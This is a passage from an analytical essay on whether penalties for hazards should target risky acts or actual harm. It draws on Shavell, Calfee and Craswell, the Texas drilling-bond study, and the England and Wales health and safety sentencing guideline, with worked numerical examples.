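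Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also question the advantage of fault-based rules. In many cases a negligent party can avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. Half of the ruptures of unlined tanks would have occurred even with a lining, so if courts can identify those cases, an owner who goes without a lining faces only a 5% chance of liability. The owner then needs $6 million to find the lining worthwhile, the same as under the strict rule. When care uses up assets, the fault-based rule can do worse than the strict one. How often this happens must depend on how well courts can reconstruct what would have happened, which seems hard for a single rupture.

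The two problems can also occur together. Miceli and Segerson point out that victims have no reason to sue a party whose remaining assets wouldn't cover both sides' legal costs. In their model, parties with less than that amount take no care and are never sued.

### Why a judgment-proof party may decline insurance

Liability insurance could make up the shortfall, but a judgment-proof party has little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses the victim would otherwise bear.

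In a numerical example from Shavell, a person with $10,000 has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, the expected loss is $1,000. Buying $1,000 of coverage at a fair price costs $100 and leaves $9,900, all of which the person still loses if the harm occurs. The expected cost rises to $1,090 ($100 plus 10% of $9,900), and full coverage would cost $5,000, so a risk-neutral person in this position never insures.

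Risk-averse people might buy insurance if they have enough to protect. With full coverage they end up with y − qh for certain, and without it they keep y with probability 1 − q and otherwise lose everything. Shavell shows that they buy full coverage if their assets are above a critical level and none if their assets are below it. Suppose the value people place on wealth rises with its square root, a common way to model risk aversion. In the $50,000 example, only people with more than about $26,300 would buy insurance.

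This result assumes that insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, the critical level of assets is higher, and people above it buy only partial coverage. Under a fault-based rule, nobody in the model buys insurance, because taking due care is a cheaper way to avoid liability. Uncertainty about how courts will judge fault could change that.

### Requiring assets or insurance

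The state could require anyone who engages in a dangerous activity to have a minimum level of assets. This keeps out the people who would take the least care, but it also keeps out some whose activity is worth having. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A firm that gains more than $100,000 from running the plant should be allowed to run it. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude the firm if it had less than that, even if it would have taken reasonable care.

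Shavell's 2005 paper shows that some asset requirement helps if, and only if, the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when people take no care. Even then, the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. Suppose the state lowers the requirement for tank owners from the full $10 million to $9.9 million. The new entrants still bear nearly all the harm they cause, so those whose expected harm exceeds their gain do very little net damage, while the rest may bring large gains.

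Compulsory insurance excludes fewer people than an asset requirement, because people need only enough money for the premium. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, whatever care people take. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and one-third would gain 15, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. An asset requirement of 50 discourages those who would gain 5, since they would face an expected liability of 5. But it also excludes people who would gain 15 but have less than 50. Full compulsory insurance costs 10, so it also discourages those who would gain 5, but anyone who can pay the premium can take part.

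Insurance can also make people more careful, if the insurer can see how careful they are. Someone with $100,000 who might do $1 million of harm saves $100 in expected liability by reducing the probability of harm by a tenth of a percentage point. If that person must carry $500,000 of coverage, the same reduction lowers the premium by $500. Shavell finds that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement.

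When insurers can't observe how much care a policyholder takes, compulsory insurance may do more harm than good. A utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections that don't affect its premium, while an uninsured one would at least have its $200 million at stake. Insurance can weaken care even for a party that an accident would bankrupt either way. If a person with $200,000 pays a $30,000 premium, only $170,000 is left to lose. An asset requirement may work better in such cases, because it doesn't weaken the incentives of those who meet it.

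Firms differ from individuals in ways that mostly favor compulsory insurance. A firm that can borrow against its expected profits can pay the premium, so the requirement shouldn't exclude firms worth having. Firms can also raise capital to meet an asset requirement, which makes a higher requirement less costly. But Shavell thinks financial requirements tend to be undesirable when the people at risk are a firm's own customers, because customers will pay less for a product they know to be dangerous.

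Another approach is to make a richer party, such as a lender, a parent company or a general contractor, share the liability. This puts more assets at stake, and a lender that can observe the borrower's precautions will insist on good ones. A lender that can't observe them will charge more interest to cover its own risk, which leaves the borrower with less to lose, just as an insurance premium does. Shavell reports that several economists therefore favor making lenders liable for only part of the harm. The richer party may also respond to the liability by reducing its own capital.

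Some governments have done the opposite and banned liability insurance. The Soviet Union did so, apparently for fear that insurance would make people careless. A ban can increase care among risk-averse people who would otherwise have insured, but it may also drive them out of activities worth doing. Prison remains a threat to people who have no money to lose, though Shavell notes that it is costly to impose. Direct safety regulation can require care regardless of a firm's assets, but a firm that complies doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may still engage in the activity too much.

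### What happened when Texas required bonds

Some of the best evidence on firms with limited assets comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a 2001 state law that made it harder for producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. The law required every producer to post a bond, a form of insurance against the damage the producer might leave behind. Insurers based premiums on a firm's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

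Firms had to comply when they renewed their annual licenses, starting in March 2002. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when the rule would reach them. In the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, Boomhower estimates the share of firms that left the industry in each twelve-month period beginning in March:

| Firms by size | Exit rate, 2001 | Exit rate, 2002 |
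|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The results match what the theory predicts if small firms had been relying on bankruptcy. Among the smallest 80% of firms, output fell by about 5% as the rule took effect, and many leases changed hands. Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production disappeared, but Boomhower notes that its social cost may have exceeded its benefit. These findings reduce the concern about excluding useful firms but don't resolve it.

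Environmental results also improved. Departing firms left behind about 16 orphan wells (unplugged wells with no active operator) a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterward. Violations of water protection rules per lease fell by about a third among the smallest 80% of firms. Well blowouts per active drilling rig fell by about two-thirds, or by about half when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures cover the whole state, so they don't show which firms improved. The declines reflect both better behavior and the departure of the worst firms.

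The study provides little evidence about very large firms. The top fifth of firms began at only about $1 million in annual revenue, and Boomhower estimates the damage from an orphan well at roughly $120,000, with many caveats. Most firms in that group could presumably have paid for ordinary accidents already, which would explain why the rule hardly affected them. We can't infer from their lack of response how a company would behave if it faced a possible loss of many billions.

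A bond also has to be large enough. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that, by states' own figures, plugging and cleaning up old wells would cost governments $151.3 billion, and taxpayers may have to cover a shortfall. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes how the bankruptcy of a company called Weatherly left Texas to cover almost all of a $10 million shortfall for plugging wells. Weatherly's top executives had received $8.6 million the year before. The model treats a firm's assets as fixed, but a firm can pay them out before it has to pay for the harm.

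### Parent companies and spun-off hazards

Large companies can limit what they stand to lose by putting dangerous operations in subsidiaries. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, to measure how this affects pollution. Before the decision, courts in some parts of the country made a parent company pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court narrowed this to parents that had run the site themselves or abused the corporate form. In other parts of the country, a narrow rule already applied.

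Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using emissions data for 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Where the decision gave parent companies more protection, their plants' toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% over the next five years, relative to the other plants. These plants also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment didn't change measurably, so the extra pollution seems to come from less care rather than more activity.

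The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, which makes sense, since a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. It was also particularly strong for plants with publicly traded parents. This comes closer than the Texas study to being evidence about large firms, because it shows that companies with money respond to a legal limit on what they can lose. But it concerns routine, self-reported pollution and subsidiaries that can't pay, so it doesn't show what happens when the harm could exceed everything the parent owns.

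A company can also hand its hazardous work to a separate firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that exposes employees to diseases that appear only many years later. The damages can be very large, and the delay gives companies time to arrange their affairs so that they never pay. In a book chapter of the same title, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries, and suggest that companies' shedding of hazardous work may be a significant problem.

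That evidence is less direct, because small firms can enter an industry for many other reasons. It also concerns hazards that a company can separate from the rest of its business, so it does not show how large companies treat the dangerous work they keep.

Large companies sometimes can't pay for the harm they cause. Akey and Appel mention government cleanup claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of its claims. These cases don't show whether the prospect of bankruptcy had made the companies less careful.

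## Deciding whether the act or the harm should trigger the penalty

A firm that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause has too little to fear from a harm-based penalty, which is a reason to penalize its risky acts instead. But act-based penalties also have problems, and ability to pay is only one of four factors in Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability and regulation. The others are knowledge of the danger, the chance of escaping a lawsuit and administrative cost. In 1993 Shavell extended the comparison to criminal enforcement, injunctions and corrective taxes. Polinsky and Shavell also consider risk aversion, and Garoupa and Obidzinski consider whether the party should be taking steps to avoid the harm.

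Shavell thinks existing law broadly follows these factors, with liability covering ordinary accidents and regulation covering serious hazards to health and the environment. But Shavell calls much of the 2003 version of this argument conjectural, so the apparent fit between law and theory only weakly supports the theory.

### Who knows how dangerous the act is

An authority can set a harm-based fine without knowing how likely the harm was. Shavell gives the example of an exposed live wire. The state may not know how likely someone is to step on it, but if someone does, the state can see how badly they are hurt.

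Suppose that an exposed wire does $100,000 of harm if someone steps on it, and that covering it costs $5,000 and removes the danger. Half of all exposed wires are in remote places and have a 1% chance of hurting someone. The other half are in busy places and have a 20% chance. Only the wires in busy places are worth covering, because their expected harm is $20,000 each, compared with $1,000 for the others. A firm that knows where its wires are and must pay $100,000 for an injury will cover only the wires in busy places.

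An authority that can't tell the wires apart has to charge the same act-based fine for all of them. If it sets the fine at the average expected harm, $10,500, firms cover every wire, which wastes $4,000 on each one in an out-of-the-way place. If covering a wire cost $15,000 instead, firms would cover none, even in busy places.

Harm is also evidence that an act was dangerous. If someone steps on one of these wires, the odds are 20 to 1 that it was in a busy place. The absence of harm is much weaker evidence of safety, since four in five of the wires in busy places also hurt nobody. Shavell makes the general point that an act's danger is harder to judge when it hasn't hurt anyone.

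A harm-based fine also gives a firm a reason to investigate the danger. Suppose the firm doesn't know which kind of wire it has but could find out with a $500 survey. If it skipped the survey, it would cover the wire for $5,000. The survey lets it cover the wire only half the time, which lowers its average cost to $3,500, including the survey and the expected damages for wires it leaves exposed. Under the act-based fine of $10,500, the firm would cover the wire regardless of the result, so it wouldn't pay for a survey.

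This idea seems to underlie one of the six conditions under which Garoupa and Obidzinski's model favors harm-based sanctions, which is that acquiring information about the act is important. The other five are that the party should be taking steps to avoid the harm, few offenders are judgment-proof, punishment is especially costly, the law is hard to change, and potential offenders know more on average than the government about the losses they could cause.

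The difficulty of changing the law matters because an act-based rule has to name the prohibited conduct, and new technology can make the rule outdated. If a new coating cut the chance that a substandard tank ruptures from 10% to 2%, the right fine for using a coated substandard tank would fall from $1 million to $200,000, and someone would have to amend the rule. The right fine for a rupture would still be $10 million.

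A harm-based fine can also deter conduct that no rule covers. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory whose pollution depends on whether it has a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases, and on how carefully it cleans the scrubber. Inspectors can easily see whether the factory has a scrubber but may not be able to check how well it is maintained. A strict penalty for pollution damage gives the firm a reason to clean its scrubber, which a penalty for not having one does not.

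All this assumes that the party understands the risk at least as well as the authority does. When the authority knows more, as with the insecticide that users don't know is carcinogenic, act-based penalties or outright prevention have the advantage. Shavell notes that the state would have no reason to intervene early if it told people about the danger, but communication is sometimes costly or impossible.

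Garoupa and Obidzinski find that when people disagree about the probability of harm, the choice between act-based and harm-based penalties depends on whether the enforcer or the average individual is better informed. But even if individuals are right on average, a harm-based penalty may not deter them correctly, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose half of tank owners think a bad tank has a 2% chance of rupturing and half think it has an 18% chance, when the real chance is 10%. Under a $10 million fine for ruptures, the optimists use the bad tank whenever it saves them more than $200,000, and the pessimists use it only if it saves them more than $1.8 million. An act-based fine of $1 million would give both groups the correct threshold.

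Authorities can partly compensate for what they don't know by regulating only what they can judge. Shavell observes that fire rules require sprinklers and marked exits, whose costs and benefits are fairly easy to assess, but usually don't limit how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. This approach leaves some dangerous conduct unregulated.

### Preventing the harm after the act

An act-based fine can leave a party with no financial reason to prevent harm once it has taken the risk. Suppose the owner of the storage tank notices a crack that raises the chance of a rupture to 60%. Draining the tank would cost $200,000 and avoid $6 million of expected harm. The owner would drain it if a rupture meant owing $10 million. But if the owner has already paid the $1 million fine for using the tank and would owe nothing more for a rupture, the only financial benefit of draining it is saving the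 chemicals.

The state could add a rule that owners must drain cracked tanks, but inspectors would have to learn of the cracks. Harm-based liability works better here because the owner is usually the one who notices a crack.

It can work even on an owner who can't pay for the whole spill. An owner with $2 million in assets faces an expected loss of $1.2 million from the cracked tank, still much more than the cost of draining it. Limited assets weaken deterrence most when harm is unlikely, but a cracked tank is likely to spill.

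None of this matters for an act like firing a gun, where the shooter can do nothing once the bullet has left.

### How many cases each trigger creates

Most dangerous behavior hurts nobody, so a legal system that penalizes only harm has far fewer cases to handle. Shavell considers a law that would penalize all the conduct that can lead to ordinary accidents, including millions of daily instances of bad driving and every sidewalk left icy. It would plausibly produce at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does.

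Victims also do much of the enforcement. Someone hit by an object falling from a crane can usually find out who was responsible, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to sue and supply evidence. Nobody has as strong a reason to report an object that fell and missed. The state could pay witnesses to report dangerous acts, but Shavell points out that some reports are hard to verify. Someone claiming damages normally has to show evidence of a loss, but there may be no way to check an accusation of speeding.

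Sometimes the act is easier to observe than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that it may be easier to determine whether an oil shipper maintains its vessels' tanks than to detect whether a tank leaked oil into the ocean. With driving, the harm may be easier to observe, since a driver who causes an accident is probably easier to catch than one who speeds without hitting anything.

Authorities also keep the cost of act-based rules down by inspecting at random and by choosing what to inspect. Shavell notes that they tend to check installed equipment, such as sprinklers, and to avoid rules about changeable behavior, such as whether people use barbecue grills safely, because enforcing those rules would often require constant monitoring.

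Random inspection can make an act-based rule cheaper to enforce than a harm-based one. Suppose that out of 1,000 tanks, 100 are substandard and ten of those will rupture. If the state spends $50,000 investigating each rupture, a harm-based rule costs $500,000 to enforce. Inspecting every tank at $2,000 apiece would cost $2 million, but inspecting a random tenth costs only $200,000. Each substandard tank then has a 10% chance of being caught, which equals its chance of rupturing, so the right act-based fine is $10 million, the same as the fine for a rupture.

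In this example, about ten owners pay under either rule. Act-based sanctions punish more people than harm-based ones when the state catches most risky acts, but an authority that inspects rarely and sets high fines can punish just as few. It then gives up the main advantage of penalizing the act, the ability to use small fines.

A harm-based rule requires fewer trials than an act-based rule, but it may not reduce prison costs. If it tries and imprisons ten people instead of a hundred, each of the ten needs a sentence about ten times as long to keep the threat equally strong. Ten people serving ten years each take up as much prison space as a hundred people serving one year each.

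### When waiting for harm doesn't deter

The best argument for penalizing the act is that the threat of paying for harm is sometimes too weak to deter risky conduct. Shavell suspects this is why the state regulates theaters, nuclear plants and food producers. A theater fire could kill many people and do far more harm than the owner could pay for. A radiation leak might cause cancers that have many other possible causes, and food poisoning can be hard to trace to its source. When harm is hard to trace, the fine for it has to exceed the harm, so even fewer firms could pay it.

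A small fine for the act can be enough in these cases. In Shavell's example, the state wants a firm to install fire extinguishers that cost $1,000. If the fine for not installing them is certain to apply, it only has to be slightly above $1,000, so a firm with little more than that can pay it. Suppose the extinguishers reduce the chance of a $10 million fire by one in a thousand. They then prevent $10,000 in expected harm, but a firm that pays only after a fire will install them only if it has at least $1 million to lose.

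The fine doesn't have to be exact, because the extinguisher rule is fault-based. The authority only has to know roughly what extinguishers cost and that they are worth more than that.

Risk aversion is a reason to prefer the smaller, more certain penalty. Suppose an owner has $12 million and could save $1.2 million by using the bad tank. The expected harm is $1 million, so society gains if the owner uses it, and an act-based fine of $1 million leaves the owner $200,000 ahead. Under the harm-based rule, the owner faces a 10% chance of losing $10 million. If the value the owner places on wealth rises with its square root, that risk is as bad as a certain loss of about $1.3 million, so the owner buys the sound tank. Polinsky and Shavell therefore treat risk aversion as another reason to prefer act-based sanctions. The reason is weaker if the owner can insure against the liability.

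### The break-even condition

These arguments for penalizing the act depend on the state catching it reasonably often. Deterring a gain of g takes assets of g/(q × pH) under a harm-based penalty and g/pA under an act-based one, counting the gain itself as an asset if the state can take it. The act-based penalty therefore needs fewer assets only when

pA > q × pH.

Each side of this inequality is the chance that someone who commits the act pays a penalty. The comparison doesn't depend on the offender's gain or the size of the harm, so it is the same for every offender who faces these probabilities.

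The same inequality determines which fine is smaller. The right act-based fine is qh/pA and the right harm-based fine is h/pH, so the act-based fine is smaller exactly when pA exceeds q × pH. The condition therefore also matters for risk-averse parties, even if they have plenty of money.

Take an owner who would save $600,000 by using the bad tank. The chance of a rupture is 10% and the state traces every rupture, so q × pH is 10%. A harm-based penalty deters this owner only if the owner has at least $6 million. The act-based penalty does better or worse depending on the inspectors:

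| Chance of catching the act (pA) | Assets needed, act-based | Assets needed, harm-based | Right act-based fine | Right harm-based fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.2 million | $6 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| 5% | $12 million | $6 million | $20 million | $10 million |

If inspectors catch half of all bad tanks, the act-based penalty deters an owner with $2 million, but the harm-based one does not. If they catch only one in twenty, neither penalty deters that owner, and only the harm-based penalty deters an owner with $8 million.

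The condition is easier to meet when harm is rare. If the chance of a rupture were one in 1,000, inspectors would need to catch only slightly more than one bad tank in 1,000 for the act-based penalty to require fewer assets. The assets required could still be far more than the owner has. At a detection rate of one in 500, deterring the owner who saves $600,000 would take assets of $300 million, compared with $600 million under the harm-based rule. So meeting the condition shows only that the act-based penalty is the better of the two, and the state may still need to inspect much more often before it deters anyone.

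Authorities may also catch a violation without penalizing it. *Sanctioning of Environmental Crime in the European Union* (Billiet, Earnhart and Rousseau, 2018) reports that prosecutors in Flanders, a region of Belgium, dismissed about 60% of environmental cases and settled 14%, and that only 8% reached a criminal judge. Judges found the offense proven in about nine out of ten of those cases. That suggests only about a fifth of all the cases ended in a settlement or a finding of guilt. About half of the dismissals were for technical reasons, such as a lack of evidence, and the rest were for policy reasons, such as the offender having since corrected the problem.

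Attrition on that scale could reverse the choice of trigger. If inspectors found half of all bad tanks but only a fifth of those cases led to a penalty, pA would fall from 50% to 10%. The act-based penalty would then have no advantage over a harm-based one that the state always enforced. Prosecutors would presumably drop some rupture cases too, but I expect they would drop fewer when someone had been seriously harmed.

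### Putting the questions in order

A designer can first ask whether the party could pay the full harm-based fine, h/pH. If it could, and it knows the danger at least as well as the authority does, it is usually better to penalize the harm than the act. Icy sidewalks are an example. The householder knows the state of the sidewalk, the victim knows where the fall happened, and a household's assets or insurance will often cover the injury.

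If the party could pay but doesn't understand the danger, informing it may be the cheapest response. Where that is impractical, the authority should penalize the act.

If the party couldn't pay, the designer should compare pA with q × pH. Theater sprinklers clearly suit an act-based penalty, because inspectors can easily check them, deadly fires are rare and the authority knows that sprinklers are worth having. When inspectors seldom find the act and the party couldn't pay for the harm, neither penalty will deter much. The state may then have to physically prevent the act or refuse permission for it, as when it fences a reservoir because polluters would be hard to catch.

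The choice is hardest when the party knows more about the risk than the authority does but couldn't pay for the harm. A harm-based penalty then deters too little, and an act-based fine relies on a poor estimate of the risk. In Shavell's formal model, which includes both problems, it is generally best to use regulation and liability together.

The table sets out which trigger each condition favors, other things being equal.

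| Condition | Trigger it favors |
|---|---|
| The party knows the danger better than the authority does | Harm |
| The authority knows the danger better and can't easily inform the party | Act |
| Safety depends on details that inspectors can't check | Harm |
| Technology changes faster than the rules can | Harm |
| The party can still prevent the harm after the act | Harm |
| The party could pay the full harm-based fine | Harm, if it also knows the risk |
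| The party couldn't pay, and pA is greater than q × pH | Act |
| The party couldn't pay, and pA is less than q × pH | Harm, or prevention if neither penalty deters |
| Victims can easily identify who hurt them | Harm |
| The harm would be hard to trace, but the act is easy to observe | Act |
| The party is risk-averse, and pA is greater than q × pH | Act |
| Each case is expensive to prosecute, and few risky acts cause harm | Harm, unless occasional inspections are enough |

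## Defining the risky act and estimating its expected harm

A court that fines a firm for a spill can measure the spill, but an authority that fines the firm for using a dangerous tank must first decide which tanks count as dangerous and estimate how much harm they cause on average.

A regulator could charge every owner the expected harm, which was $1 million for the substandard tank. It could require reasonable care and let inspectors or courts decide afterward whether an owner took it. Or it could write a specific rule, such as requiring every tank to have a lining, and fine owners who break it.

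### Prices and sanctions

The charge is what Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) calls a price, which is money the state takes for something it permits. The other two designs are sanctions, which are penalties for something it forbids. According to *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 page of reviews from the Cato Institute, a price rises gradually with risk, while a sanction imposes the full penalty as soon as a firm crosses the legal line.

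Because of that jump, a sanction can still work when its size is quite wrong. Suppose inspectors find every tank, and the $300,000 lining cuts the chance of a rupture from 10% to 5%. Under a correct charge, the lining saves the owner $500,000, so the owner buys it. If the authority mistakenly thinks a rupture does only $5 million of harm, the lining saves just $250,000 in charges, so the owner doesn't buy it. But if the authority requires a lining and bases the fine for not having one on the same mistaken estimate, the fine is 10% of $5 million, or $500,000, and the owner still buys the lining.

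Overestimating harm is also less of a problem under a sanction than under a charge, because careful owners don't pay the sanction. If the authority overestimates the harm from a rupture at $30 million, the charge for a lined tank rises from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and some owners give up storage that was worth having.

Setting the required level of precaution wrongly is a more serious mistake. Suppose the authority demands a second lining, which costs another $600,000 and cuts the chance of a rupture only from 5% to 4%, preventing $100,000 of expected harm. If the fine for anything less is $1 million, the owner buys both linings for $900,000, and society loses $500,000 on the second. An owner who faced a correct charge would not have bought the second lining.

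Cooter recommends sanctions when officials know what behavior is best but can't measure the harm in particular cases, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know what behavior is best.

For rare disasters, officials may know neither. A sanction still seems easier to design than a charge, as it was for fire extinguishers. Suppose a $300,000 precaution might prevent anything from $3 million to $300 million of expected harm. Officials can require the precaution without narrowing that range, because it costs less than even the lowest estimate of the harm it prevents. They would need to narrow the range to set a charge, since the right amount at the top is a hundred times the right amount at the bottom.

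A sanction may also leave too many owners storing chemicals, as other fault-based rules can. A single standard for all owners also suits some better than others, a problem Shavell has modeled.

### When firms don't know where the line is

A firm required to take "reasonable" care often can't tell how much care a court will demand. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that this uncertainty can lead firms to take too little care or too much. The chance of escaping liability weakens the incentive to be careful, but taking more care also lowers the chance of having to pay, as in Craswell's work on multipliers.

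As before, x is spending on precautions and q(x)h is the expected harm. The chance of having to pay, pA(x), now falls as x rises. If a firm at fault pays the expected harm, it minimizes

x + pA(x) × q(x)h.

At the level of care that is best for society, the last dollar of precautions prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. The firm saves only pA of that dollar, so it falls short by 1 − pA. The same dollar also lowers its chance of paying at all, by −pA′(x), and each unit of that reduction is worth q(x)h. The firm will go beyond the best level of care if, at that level,

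−pA′(x) × q(x)h > 1 − pA(x),

and it will stop short if the left side is smaller.

Suppose a firm has taken the best level of care, $500,000 of expected harm remains, and there is a 40% chance that a court will find the care inadequate. Spending another $10,000 on precautions would prevent about $10,000 of expected harm, which lowers the firm's expected penalty by $4,000. If the extra precautions also cut the chance of a penalty by two percentage points, the firm saves another $10,000. The total saving of $14,000 exceeds the $10,000 cost, so the firm takes too much care. If the chance falls by only one point, the total saving is $9,000, and the firm takes too little care.

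Calfee and Craswell show that firms may take too much care even when courts are right on average, meaning they are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. Firms are most likely to take too little care when the best conduct leaves almost no expected harm, because a firm then gains little by lowering its chance of being held liable. This may not apply to a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, since the expected harm can still be large.

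The usual formula for the fine, expected harm divided by the probability of detection, can also give the wrong amount. If the firm in the example faced a flat fine instead, spending the extra $10,000 would benefit it only by lowering its chance of paying the fine. If that spending lowers the chance by two percentage points, the right fine is $500,000. The usual formula gives $1.25 million, two and a half times the right amount.

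One remedy is to charge the firm only for the expected harm beyond what it would have caused by just meeting the standard. The penalty for a small violation is then small, so the firm no longer has a strong reason to take more care than the standard requires. Under this rule firms take too little care, never too much, and dividing the penalty by the probability of detection corrects this exactly. But the court has to estimate expected harm twice, once for what the firm did and once for what it should have done.

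Courts could also change the standard itself, requiring less care where firms take too much and more where they take too little. Calfee and Craswell find that this usually shifts behavior in the intended direction, but they note that very little is known about how rewording a standard affects courts' decisions. Risk aversion also complicates the adjustment because it pushes firms toward more care.

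The jump in the penalty at the legal line therefore helps when officials are unsure how large the penalty should be, but causes trouble when firms are unsure where the line is. Under a charge, which has no such jump, a risk-neutral firm expects to pay the right amount and takes the right care if the authority's estimates are right on average and the firm can't predict the error in its own case.

Companies have their own reasons to want clarity. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that more uncertainty makes a firm more likely to draw the regulator's disapproval, with no comparable benefit. They say this explains why large corporations lobby for clearer standards and will even accept less favorable rules to get them.

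### Complying with the measure instead of the aim

A specific rule removes most of the doubt about what counts as a violation, but it has to name something inspectors can check, and that may be only loosely related to safety.

Suppose the rule requires a signed log of weekly tank inspections. A real inspection costs $2,000 and prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Signing the log without looking at the tank costs almost nothing. If the authority checks only the log, it can't tell whether anyone inspected the tank, and a larger fine for missing entries will produce more signatures without necessarily increasing inspections.

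The same thing can happen with a company's whole compliance program. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec writes that American law, in fields from environmental protection to securities, reduces or eliminates a company's liability if the company can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance structure. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they may be largely for show.

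Rewarding a proxy for safe conduct weakens deterrence if the proxy doesn't change the conduct itself. Suppose the correct expected penalty for a company's conduct is $1 million, and a $100,000 compliance program halves that penalty without changing the conduct. The company gains a net $400,000, and its expected penalty is now half what it should be. A law on AI could similarly penalize either careless development or the failure to publish a particular document. Failure to publish is easier to prove, but a company can publish the document without becoming any safer.

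Authorities can also check the substance, for instance by opening the tank to see whether the log is accurate. This costs more and requires some of the judgment that the specific rule was supposed to avoid.

### When the public and the enforcer disagree about the danger

The estimate of risk can also be a matter of dispute. Langlais and Obidzinski (2014), in *The structure of fines in the light of political competition*, compare fines when citizens and the government disagree about the probability of harm. Let qG be the government's estimate and qC the citizens' estimate, and let p be the detection probability, which is the same for acts and harms in their model. If the government's estimate guides policy, the right fines are

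act-based: f = qG × h/p

harm-based: f = (qG/qC) × h/p.

As with the optimistic and pessimistic tank owners, the government has to adjust only the harm-based fine for what owners believe about the risk. If the government thinks a bad tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and owners think 5%, the fine for a rupture has to be $20 million instead of $10 million, assuming every rupture is detected. The act-based fine and the adjusted harm-based fine then deter equally, but both are wrong if the government has misjudged the risk.

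Langlais and Obidzinski then let citizens vote on the fines. Suppose an act might do $10,000 of harm and the government puts the probability at 10%. If detection is certain, the right act-based fine is $1,000. Everyone can commit the act, and people's gains from it are spread evenly between zero and $1,600. If citizens put the probability at 9%, most of them expect to obey the law and vote for a fine of $1,250, partly because other people's fines lower their taxes. If they put it at 6%, most expect to break the law and vote for a fine of $300. A modest change in public opinion can move the fine from too high to far too low. The first case seems more relevant to industrial hazards, since most voters will never own a chemical tank.

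Langlais and Obidzinski also conclude that voters choose harm-based fines when they think harm is more likely than the government does, and act-based fines when they think it is less likely. Their equations seem to imply the opposite. In the model, the government sets taxes using its own forecast of fine revenue. If it thinks harm is more likely than voters do, it promises tax cuts funded by harm-based fines that voters don't expect to pay, which should make those fines more attractive to voters. The proof is available only on request, so this result is best treated with caution.

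### How England and Wales fines companies for creating risk

Courts in England and Wales have a detailed system for setting fines for risks that hurt nobody. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for those courts, issued one for health and safety offenses that applies to organizations sentenced since February 1, 2016. In its consultation on the draft, the Council noted criticism that earlier fines had been too low for the harm caused, the offender's culpability and sometimes the offender's means. Pump Court Chambers' *Sentencing Guidelines for HSE Offences and public bodies* (2026) still treats the guideline as current.

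A prosecutor doesn't have to prove an injury. In the guideline's words, "The offence is in creating a risk of harm." The court first grades the seriousness of the harm that the company risked, from level A, which includes death, down to level C. It then grades the likelihood of that harm. Together these grades give a harm category:

| Likelihood of harm | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
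| High | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 | 4, toward the bottom of the range |

Culpability, the next factor, is very high for a deliberate breach or flagrant disregard for the law, and high if the company fell far short of the proper standard, for example by ignoring employees' concerns. It is medium if the company had safety systems but didn't follow them well enough, so a safety program that exists mainly on paper doesn't by itself qualify a company for the lowest grade. It is low if the company made significant but inadequate efforts, or if its failings were minor and isolated.

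The starting point for the fine then depends on turnover. There are separate tables for micro, small, medium and large organizations. The British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences* gives the threshold for a large one as £50 million. Its starting points are:

| Culpability | Harm category 1 | Harm category 2 | Harm category 3 | Harm category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | £4 million | £2 million | £1 million | £500,000 |
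| High | £2.4 million | £1.1 million | £540,000 | £240,000 |
| Medium | £1.3 million | £600,000 | £300,000 | £130,000 |
| Low | £300,000 | £100,000 | £35,000 | £10,000 |

A hypothetical company with a turnover of £80 million keeps chemicals in a corroded tank. Workers have complained, but the managers have done nothing. An inspector finds the tank before it ruptures, and nobody is hurt.

Ignoring the complaints makes the company's culpability high. A rupture could kill someone, which is level A harm, and the court judges the likelihood to be medium. That puts the case in harm category 2, with a starting point of £1.1 million and a range of £550,000 to £2.9 million. Thirty people worked near the tank, so the court must consider moving up a category or substantially up the range. Suppose it moves up the range to £1.8 million.

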